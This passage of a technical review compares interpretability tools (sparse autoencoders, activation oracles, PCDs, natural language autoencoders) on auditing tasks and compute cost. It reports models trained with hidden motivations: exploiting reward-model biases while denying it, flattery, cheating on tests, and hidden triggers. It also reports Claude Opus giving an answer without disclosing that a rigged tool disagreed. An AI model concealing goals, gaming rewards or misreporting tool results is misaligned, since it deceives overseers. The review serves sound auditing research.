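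Some of the early improvement also depended on keeping concepts active. In a run with 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped activating. Huang and colleagues added a small loss that pushes inactive concepts towards the activations they match best, which kept over 90% of concepts active. Without it, the auto-interp score stopped rising between 36 and 72 million tokens.

### Answers with and without the concept list

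To test the decoder, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on conversations in which Llama had assumed something about the user, such as their job or marital status. They trained on 78 such attributes and tested on two others, gender and age. For comparison, they trained a LatentQA decoder on the same data, with the same architecture but with the whole activation as input.

With little pretraining, the PCD did much worse than LatentQA. From 36 million tokens on, it did about as well, even though its decoder received only 16 concepts per token. Huang and colleagues also tried using their best SAE, with frozen weights, as the PCD's encoder. This performed poorly, so a dictionary whose latents are easier to label is not necessarily a better input for a decoder.

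The PCD did better in other tests. In one, the decoder had to detect that a disguised prompt was about to make Llama give dangerous instructions. When the disguise was a story about a dream, the PCD succeeded 50% of the time, while LatentQA and asking Llama directly succeeded less than 30% of the time. With a more complicated disguise, the PCD's list of 16 concepts left out too much, and removing the list at test time more than tripled the PCD's score. Each method was scored on its best of three wordings of the question, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

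Without the concept list, the PCD has the same architecture as LatentQA, and both were trained on the same data, but the PCD did substantially better. Huang and colleagues think training with the list helps the decoder pick up finer details. If this holds for other models, a dictionary could improve a decoder even when nobody reads the dictionary's concepts.

The last comparison favours SAEs as dictionaries. Huang and colleagues added directions for 58 concepts, such as oceans or denim, to Llama's activations. The PCD's decoder named the added concept far more often than LatentQA did. But when they looked up the 16 dictionary entries closest to each direction, the SAE's labels were directly relevant more often than the PCD's. They conclude that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying activations.

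### Finding a hidden motivation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared an NLA with an SAE in the auditing game described earlier, in which a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 has dozens of odd habits and one hidden motivation. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to act on 47 of them without admitting it. The auditor wins by showing that the model knows its habits exploit the reward model's errors.

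The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, according to Anthropic. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The SAE did not reliably raise the win rate in any version of the game. It had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. In earlier work with the same model, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. A wider SAE would not solve this. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept usually gets its own latent only if it appears often enough in the training text. This SAE's training text did not include the invented documents.

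They were missing from the NLA's training text too. But the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on them, so its weights already contained the connection that the auditor needed. Its descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an auditor of a real model would also start from that model. But the test can't show whether the NLA got the motivation from the activations or from its own weights. An NLA that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two.

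The comparison used the same layer, generic training text and auditing agent for both methods. It did not match compute or parameter count, since an NLA consists of two language models and an SAE of two matrices. The scoring may also have favoured the NLA slightly, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, and an NLA's output presents such evidence in plain words.

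When the auditor could search only the pretraining text, which included the invented documents, it often found those documents almost immediately, and an NLA added nothing. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the auditor found.

### Oracles and earlier tools

Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on four auditing tasks against the best earlier tools that use a model's internals. Two of those tools used the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to a middle-layer activation to see which words score highest.

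| What the tool had to find | Oracle | Best earlier tool | Type of earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word (Taboo) | 21% | 4% | Logit lens |
| A secret instruction, written in code in the prompt | 59% | 52% | Logit lens |
| The user's gender, which the model denies knowing | Higher | Lower | SAE |
| The subject of harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 | Activation differences |

The gender task is the only one where an SAE was the leading alternative to an oracle. On Taboo, oracles beat the logit lens by a large margin. SAEs were among the tools available for that task, but an SAE-based pipeline designed for it might do better.

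Researchers tuned the earlier tools more for each task. For the first three tasks, they had optimised pipelines of one to four steps by hand, while Karvonen and colleagues only had to choose between two questions for the oracle. For the last task, the earlier tool needed about 100 trial runs to set the strength of an intervention, while the oracle received one fixed question. However, the oracle had already trained on a million examples, and the logit lens needs no training. An oracle saves an analyst time on each new task but needs more compute at the start.

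The tie on the last task may be weak evidence about either tool. The auditor earned two points for identifying the subject, such as risky financial advice. It could earn more only by noticing that the model was misaligned in general, and most of the test models were not.

Without the wider mix of training tasks, the oracles only matched the best earlier internal tools on the first three tasks, to within the margin of error.

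### The same agent with an SAE or an oracle

The benchmark *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of oracles and SAEs. It uses 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

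Sheshadri and colleagues tested the SAE and the oracle under similar conditions. Both tools used activations from 50 general prompts and were refined on the same 12 models. With the SAE, the agent received the 50 strongest latents at each token, after a language model had removed tokens whose latents had no common theme. With the oracle, the agent received five answers per token. The tools differed in their layers, original training data and compute.

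The agent did better with the oracle than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The SAE brought little benefit for any type of model, though it did help with one model that opposed regulation of AI. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the oracle. This model was one of those used to refine the tools, so both results may be better than usual.

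Some failures came more from the agent than from the SAE. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE produced latents about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Such an agent may find an oracle's sentence easier to use than a list of latents. If so, a more capable agent could narrow the gap between SAEs and oracles.

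Neither tool did as well as methods that need no access to activations. The success rate was 35.5% with chat alone and 58.0% when a second language model wrote varied openings for the target to complete. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, tools that used the model's internals lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average.

Developers of decoders ran most of these tests. AuditBench is not fully independent either, because Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-authored the AuditBench, oracle and NLA papers. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* independently tested the public Qwen3 oracles and reported less favourable results.

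### The case for training tools end to end

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the LatentQA and PCD papers, argues that researchers should train interpretability tools directly on the tasks the tools are meant to do. Huang and colleagues explain that many questions about a model have answers that can serve as training data. For example, researchers can check a tool's prediction of what the model will do by running the model. They could also train a tool to switch off the neurons behind a given behaviour, rewarding it when the behaviour disappears and penalising it when other behaviours change. A tool that does such a task well must have learned something true about the model's internals, and more data and compute should improve it.

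Such a tool would be another network that nobody can read, so Steinhardt and his co-authors want its information to pass through something people can inspect, which in a PCD is the concept list. They value the list because people can read it, whether or not its concepts are the true building blocks of the interpreted model. Future versions could also show how concepts relate to one another.

The list of active concepts helped check the decoder's answers in one example, where Llama refused harmful requests. Llama usually cited the user's safety, but the PCD's decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a label about legal contexts and responsibility. This supports the decoder's answer, but the label also covers full stops and references to future events. Checking how often the concept is active on harmless requests would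 make the evidence much stronger.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring understanding from good performance. A decoder can perform well by recovering the surrounding text, and the PCD's pretraining rewards this because its target is ordinary web text, not Llama's behaviour. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a decoder trained for reconstruction can also identify activations without describing them well. Steinhardt's approach therefore needs tasks that a tool can't do well without learning about the model's internals.

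Finding such tasks may be harder than adding data. The PCD's concept scores levelled off within an eightfold range of training text. Another team's post, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reports marginal gains in capability from giving oracles better conversations and activations from more layers.

### The case for understanding the parts

Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal of understanding neural networks completely, from the bottom up. Networks combine simple parts into complicated computations, and different computations can produce the same output. We could distinguish these computations by describing the parts and how they connect. A decoder gives only a conclusion, and checking it requires another method.

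Karvonen and colleagues concede much of this about their own oracles. Researchers can combine SAE latents into an explanation, test it by changing individual latents, and build on it in later work. An oracle answers a question without showing how it reached the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise similar concerns about NLAs. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, and the verbalizer may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE's much simpler calculation leaves less room for such inferences. A model may also be unable to put some information into words. For example, it might be unable to describe a hidden trigger for its own bad behaviour, even though methods that examine its internals directly can detect the trigger.

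These are good reasons to keep developing dictionaries, but current SAEs are far from the complete account that Gao wants. Even his team's largest SAE lost information that GPT-4 uses. SAEs also can't express information that a model stores in a nonlinear form, though a decoder might be able to read it. And in the audits above, an agent with a list of latents usually found little more than an agent without one.

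Dictionaries have been more useful for checking a decoder's claims. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the difference. The NLA's text suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own answer. When the researchers traced the reply with SAE features, they found that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, and that Opus's earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did.

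## What share of the interpreted model's training compute does each method need?

Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B in about ten hours on a single GPU. Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries took roughly twice as much compute as pretraining the smallest model they cover. These totals depend on what each team set out to build as well as on the method it used, so it helps to work out how much compute each method needs for a given amount of training.

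### Deriving the shares

Suppose the interpreted model has N parameters and L layers, and its pretraining used D tokens. By the usual rule, pretraining took 6ND FLOP. An interpretability method trains on T tokens.

An SAE's two matrices hold 2nd numbers, where n is the number of latents and d the length of an activation, so training takes 12nd FLOP per token. One SAE in every layer takes 12ndLT in total. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² parameters, which makes N about 12Ld². Dividing by the pretraining compute gives

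SAE share = 12ndLT / (6 × 12Ld² × D) = (n/d) × (T/D) / 6

Producing the activations takes one forward pass, or 2N FLOP per token, which adds T/(3D) to the share. A single pass yields the activations of every layer, so this compute doesn't grow with the number of dictionaries. For example, training a dictionary for every layer, each 32 times as wide as the activation, on a thousandth as many tokens as the model would take 0.53% of pretraining compute, plus 0.03% for the activations. A dictionary for just one layer would take 1/L of the 0.53% but nearly all of the 0.03%, unless the layer is early.

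For a decoder the size of the interpreted model, trained with LoRA, each token takes 4N FLOP for training and another 2N for the interpreted model's own forward pass. The total is 6NT, so

decoder share = T/D

This formula doesn't include the model's size or number of layers. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles read activations from three depths without extra compute, whereas dictionaries for three layers take three times the compute of a dictionary for one.

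Labelling involves no training, so its compute is

number of features × tokens per label × 2 × parameters of the explainer

These formulas leave out failed runs, tuning and the extra compute that attention needs for long texts. The decoder formula also assumes that the decoder and the interpreted model process equal numbers of tokens. Updating all of a decoder's weights, as Karvonen and colleagues did for Claude Haiku 3.5, raises its share by a third. The SAE formula treats the SAE as an ordinary dense network, but with TopK only a few latents need decoder computation and weight updates. Software that exploits this could reduce training compute from 12nd to little more than 2nd per token.

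### What decoders have taken

Most teams report GPU time, so the table converts it to FLOP. An H100 or H200 can do about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so an hour at 40% utilization comes to 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The pretraining totals are assumptions, based on the figures usually quoted for these models. If a model's true total is twice the assumed one, the true share is half the figure shown.

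| Training run | Reported size | Assumed pretraining tokens | Compute share (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle for Qwen3-8B | 10 H100 hours | 36 trillion | 0.8 × 10^−5 |
| Oracle for Gemma-2-9B | 12 H100 hours | 8 trillion | 4 × 10^−5 |
| Oracle for Llama-3.3-70B | 90 H200 hours | 15 trillion | 2 × 10^−5 |
| PCD for Llama-3.1-8B | 72 million tokens | 15 trillion | 1 × 10^−5 |
| NLA for Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning only | 576 H100 hours | 14 trillion | 4 × 10^−4 |

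The oracle for Llama took nine times as long as the one for Qwen, which fits the formula because Llama has nearly nine times as many parameters. The shares differ mainly because the developers pretrained the models for different lengths of time. Gemma-2-9B has the highest share of the three only because its pretraining was the shortest.

Counting tokens gives lower figures than counting hours. The oracles trained on about 65 million tokens, so T/D is 2 × 10^−6 for Qwen, 4 × 10^−6 for Llama and 8 × 10^−6 for Gemma, four to five times lower than in the table. The gap may exist because the GPUs ran at about 9% of their peak speed instead of 40%. Karvonen and colleagues recomputed every activation during training, by running the original model with the LoRA add-on switched off, because storing activations for whole passages would have taken too much space. They also ran Llama in 8-bit form, which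 can slow training. Alternatively, the 65 million tokens may not include all the text that the interpreted model had to process.

Huang and colleagues give no GPU time for the PCD, so its share comes from a token count. For every 16 tokens that pass through the encoder, the interpreted model processes 32 and the decoder trains on 32. If the interpreted model stops at the layer they use, about halfway up, training takes about 10N FLOP per encoder token, including a small amount for the encoder. Over 72 million encoder tokens, the total is 8 × 10^−6 of the interpreted model's pretraining compute. Running the interpreted model to the last layer would raise it to 10^−5.

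NLAs need more compute because the verbalizer has to generate text before it can train on it. For each token of description, generation takes 2N FLOP, training the verbalizer takes about 6N, and running a frozen copy to compute the penalty on its word choice takes another 2N. Training the reconstructor takes about 4N if the activation comes from two-thirds of the way up the model, because the reconstructor keeps only the layers below the activation. The total is about 14N per token of description, or a share of about 2.3 × T/D (own arithmetic, ignoring prompts).

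Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on Gemma-3-27B for a day and a half on 16 H100s. The share in the table probably overstates the FLOP used, because GPUs usually run well below 40% utilization when generating text one token at a time. But it leaves out the compute for the warm start, including the summaries Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. A shorter run can take far less compute. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs for Qwen3-8B learned from about a million descriptions of at most 150 tokens each, which by the same formula took about 10^−5 of pretraining compute.

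### What dictionaries have taken

Gao and colleagues fitted their compute law to SAEs trained on a single layer of GPT-4, each of which took between a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The largest share is close to an oracle's, but each SAE covers only one layer.

OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, almost certainly took more. OpenAI has published neither the length of GPT-4's activation vectors nor its pretraining compute. If each vector has 10,000 numbers and pretraining took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, training the SAE took about 0.4% of pretraining compute as a dense network, or 0.07% with software that makes full use of sparsity (own arithmetic from these guesses).

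Training dictionaries for a whole model takes much more compute. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 if you count versions with different sparsity. The team reports using more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so that is at least 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

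That is about 13% of the combined pretraining compute of the 2B and 9B models, assuming 2 trillion and 8 trillion tokens. Most of it went into variety:

| Dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents each | Share of pretraining (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| One layer, one place, one sparsity level | 0.01% |
| Every layer, one place, one sparsity level | 0.4% |
| Every layer, three places, one sparsity level | 1.3% |
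| Every layer, three places, five sparsity levels | 7% |

The second row is a check on the formula, which gives 0.6%. The two differ because Gemma 2 9B has about 40% more parameters than 12Ld². Adding up 12ndT for every SAE in the release, with an average of five sparsity levels each, gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 19% of GPT-3's training compute. Lieberum and colleagues' reported total is therefore about what the formula gives, plus a little for producing the activations and for tests.

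By the same count, training the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B used compute equal to about 45% of the model's pretraining compute, compared with 10% for the 9B model. The 2B model was pretrained on a quarter as much text, but its SAEs were trained on just as many tokens. Half of the compute for the 2B model's SAEs went to those with a million latents, which covered only three layers.

The share also depends on how many tokens researchers choose to train on. *Gemma Scope* includes a dictionary with 524,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, trained on 8 billion tokens, which took 0.4% of pretraining compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes SAEs of the same width, trained for the same layer on at most 500 million tokens, or 0.02% of pretraining compute.

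Storage was the other large expense. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from one place in one layer filled about 100 tebibytes. They calculate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. They stored the activations so they could try new settings and retrain SAEs at will. A team that knew all its settings in advance could train every SAE during one pass and store very little.

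SAEs also make good use of hardware. In one example, Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of their chips' peak speed, while the oracle runs may have reached 9%. At that rate, the oracles would have needed over five times as much hardware time for the same number of FLOP. Comparing the methods by FLOP therefore understates the hardware time that decoders need relative to SAEs, at least with the software these two teams used.

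### When a full set of features costs more than the model

When Anthropic announced its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, it wrote that the compute needed to find every feature with the same approach "would vastly exceed the compute used to train the model". Templeton and colleagues describe those dictionaries as incomplete. Anthropic did not publish the width or the number of tokens behind its statement, but the formula shows which values would make it true.

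With one SAE in every layer, training the SAEs takes as much compute as pretraining when (n/d) × (T/D) = 6. If the SAEs trained on as much text as the model did, they would reach this point with only six times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. Nobody trains SAEs on that much text. For Llama-3.1-8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents would have to train on about 3.5 trillion tokens to match the model's pretraining compute (own arithmetic with the model's actual size).

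The cost rises much faster if the aim is to find rare concepts. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a concept that appears once in n tokens needs about n working latents. If an SAE also has to see each such concept 1,000 times, it needs 1,000n training tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives:

| Working latents per dictionary | Training tokens | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 billion | 0.7% of pretraining | 22% |
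| 100 million | 100 billion | 68% | 22 times pretraining |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 68 times pretraining | 2,200 times |

The figures are this report's own calculations, and the 1,000 examples are a guess. On these assumptions, a dictionary for one layer takes as much compute to train as the model at about 120 million latents, and dictionaries for every layer together take that much at about 21 million latents each. Making full use of sparsity would multiply those widths by about 2.5. The one-layer threshold is only about twice as high for a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, at about 250 million latents.

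Anthropic's statement is therefore plausible if a full set includes concepts that appear less than once in a few hundred million tokens. A model that can answer questions about obscure people and places has presumably learned many such concepts. But the statement concerns one technique in 2024. If an SAE could learn a rare concept from 10 examples, the compute requirements in the table would fall a hundredfold. The billion-latent dictionary for one layer would then take about 70% as much compute as pretraining.

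Decoders avoid this problem because they don't list features. A decoder can name a rare concept because it learned the words for it in pretraining, so the concept doesn't need its own latent or have to appear in the interpretability data. The activation still has to contain the concept in a form the decoder can read, and training has to teach the decoder to read it. Nobody has measured how a concept's rarity affects either condition, as Templeton and colleagues did for dictionaries.

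### Labels can cost more than the dictionary

Take dictionaries with 131,000 latents in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, trained on 8 billion tokens. Training them takes about 0.23% of the model's pretraining compute. There are then 4.2 million latents to label. The explainer in Paulo and colleagues' pipeline reads 40 passages of 32 tokens, which comes to about 2,000 tokens per label once instructions and the answer are included (an assumption). With a 70-billion-parameter explainer, labelling takes

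4.2 million × 2,000 × 2 × 70 billion = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

or 0.16% of pretraining. Testing every label by both detection and fuzzing takes about 37,000 more tokens each and adds 3%, thirteen times the compute of training the dictionaries (own arithmetic). Researchers usually avoid most of this by scoring a sample of a few hundred labels.

Labelling takes even more compute relative to training when the training run is small. Huang and colleagues labelled all 32,768 of their PCD's concepts. With a 70-billion-parameter explainer and 2,000 tokens per label, that would take about one and a half times as much compute as training the PCD. With an 8-billion-parameter explainer, it would take about a sixth as much compute as training.

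Checking precision takes more compute than any other step. In the earlier example of a rare latent with an overly broad label, it took about 17 million tokens. Checking six such latents with a 70-billion-parameter scorer would take as much compute as the hourly estimate for training the Qwen3-8B oracle (own arithmetic).

### Running costs

Training happens once, but the running cost returns with every activation someone wants to read. Here dictionaries have a large advantage. To find which latents are active, an SAE needs only its encoder, or 2nd FLOP. The table compares this with running Llama-3.1-8B forward on the same token:

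| Tool | Extra compute for each activation (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| SAE with 32,768 latents | 1.7% of a forward pass |
| SAE with 131,072 latents | 7% |
| SAE with 16.8 million latents | 9 forward passes |
| Oracle, 50 activations in one question | about 2 forward passes |
| NLA | about 500 forward passes |

The oracle's figure is based on the decoder processing 100 tokens: 50 activations, a 30-token question and a 20-token answer. Asking about one activation at a time would take about 50 forward passes per activation.

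An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to run one on every token during a production model's reinforcement learning, though they think it might be feasible with SAEs or linear probes. They also find it impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the NLA would write 5 million tokens.

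For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning in the earlier table took as much compute as describing about 30 million activations. Describing a few thousand activations for an audit adds little to that. Describing every token of a billion-token training run would take over 30 times as much compute as training the NLA, or 1.2% of Gemma's pretraining compute (own arithmetic).

The SAE's compute advantage shrinks if a language model has to read its output. With 32 active latents and labels of 15 tokens, an auditing agent reads 480 tokens per activation, about as many as an NLA writes. An agent larger than the interpreted model would use more compute reading the labels than the NLA uses writing its description, though the agent would have to read that description too. The SAE's low compute use therefore helps most when software can search for particular latents and pass on only the tokens where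 they are active. This works because an SAE's latents stay the same from one text to the next. An NLA's wording changes, so the NLA has to write all of its output before software can search it.

### What the decoder shares leave out

An SAE starts with random directions, whereas a decoder usually starts as a copy of the interpreted model. The copy can already process English, encodes facts about the world and can, to some extent, interpret its own activations. T/D does not include the compute used to learn any of this.

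If the copy's pretraining counted towards the method, every decoder in the first table would have a share of just over 100%. An NLA's share would be closer to 170%, because its reconstructor is a second copy with about a third of the layers removed. Labelling also uses a pretrained model. Paulo and colleagues' explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, took almost nine times as much compute to pretrain as an 8-billion-parameter Llama (own arithmetic).

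The lower figure is the right one for a developer deciding which methods it has enough compute to use, because the model already exists and copying it takes almost no compute. But that figure is misleading as a measure of how efficiently a method turns compute into understanding. The 65 million tokens that trained the oracles mostly taught a capable model to read a new kind of input. Training an oracle from random weights would also require teaching it language, which would take far more than 65 million tokens.

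The borrowed pretraining also affects how the methods scale, because a developer that builds a better model gets a better starting point for its decoder without increasing the interpretability budget. Dictionaries such as SAEs get no similar benefit, and Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same error. So even if a decoder and an SAE each use a constant share of pretraining compute, the decoder may improve faster from one generation of models to the next. However, a decoder with more knowledge can also guess more, so its better answers may depend less on the activations.

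The shares also reflect how much compute researchers chose to use. A share of 10^−5 for an oracle might mean that oracles need very little compute, or that nobody has tried a large one. A decoder for Llama-3.1-8B would have to train on about 2 trillion tokens to use the same 13% of pretraining compute as the Gemma Scope project. That is 30,000 times as many tokens as Karvonen and colleagues used, and researchers would run out of questions with known answers long before reaching it.

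To find how much compute a method needs, researchers have to fix a level of quality and measure how much compute it takes to reach it. Few experiments allow this. The concept scores of Huang and colleagues' PCD levelled off beyond 100 million tokens, at about 10^−5 of Llama's pretraining, so more compute in the same recipe would probably not help. The SAEs behind the GPT-4 compute law were still improving at a similar share, and Claude's NLAs still gained reconstruction quality late in training. The tests of both measured only reconstruction, so they don't show how much compute would make either method good enough for an auditor.

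### Building interpretability into pretraining

All the methods discussed so far use extra compute after the model is trained. The company Guide Labs instead changes pretraining itself, which makes the language model slightly worse.

Its model Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes, has a concept module between the main network and the final step that predicts the next token. The module rebuilds the network's last internal state as

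h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

where k̂ contains concepts from a fixed library of more than 33,000, û contains concepts that the model found by itself, and ε is whatever remains. Because the final step is linear, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from the three parts. An automated pipeline labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with the library's concepts, and the model learned to detect them while it learned to predict text.

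Guide Labs trained four families of models, with and without this module, over three orders of magnitude of compute. As compute grew, the best loss at each budget fell at the same rate with and without the module, but it was higher by a small constant amount with the module. The company used much smaller models to forecast Steerling-8B's final loss to within 0.11 nats.

A constant gap in loss can waste a larger share of compute as models grow. Suppose the gap is 0.02 nats and the removable loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.05 (invented values). At a model size where the removable loss is 1 nat, an ordinary model reaches the interpretable model's loss with 67% of the compute, so the module wastes a third. At a larger size, where the removable loss is 0.5 nats, 46% is enough, so the module wastes over half. If the ratio between the two loss curves were constant instead, the wasted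 share would stay the same. Either way, a small gap can waste far more compute than any decoder in the first table uses, and the announcement does not give the gap's size.

Labelling the text also takes compute. If an annotator with M parameters reads all of the pretraining text once, it uses M/(3N) of the pretraining compute, where N is the interpreted model's parameter count. A 1-billion-parameter annotator would add about 4% to the pretraining compute of an 8-billion-parameter model (own arithmetic with an assumed size). Developers could reuse the labelled text for later models, which would spread this compute across them.

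Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves to four properties of the concept module. They measure how accurately it detects the library's concepts, how separate it keeps them from the ones the model discovered, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well the learned concepts match their human labels. All four improved with compute. Compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation between models. A law with separate terms for parameters and tokens explained 62% to 94%:

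m(P, D) = e ± (A_P × P^(−α) + A_D × D^(−β))

Here m is the property, P the number of parameters and e the value that m approaches. More parameters mainly helped the model detect concepts and keep the two kinds apart, while more data mainly brought the learned concepts closer to their labels. Unlike with the other methods, a developer can forecast how readable a model will be before training it. For Steerling-8B, three of the four properties were close to the forecast, and the fourth, the separation of concepts, was better than forecast.

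But Guide Labs is testing its own product, and its tests measure the interface it trained the model to provide. A model trained to detect labelled concepts should get better at it with scale, just as it gets better at predicting text. This doesn't show that people can understand how the model reaches its conclusions. The module explains the last step of the computation, but the main network that produces the internal state is as hard to read as before. None of the four properties measures whether an auditor could find a hidden motivation.

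Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B at 48.2 and DeepSeek 7B at 49.3, each of which used about twice the compute. The lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where Steerling-8B scored 44.4 and the others 13.1 and 17.4. Without that test, Steerling-8B averages 52.9 and the other two 54.0 and 54.6 (own arithmetic). The older models probably saw less mathematics in training, a difference unrelated to the concept module. The paired runs with and without the module are much better evidence that it does little harm to performance, and an outside group could repeat them at the smaller sizes with a fraction of Steerling-8B's compute.
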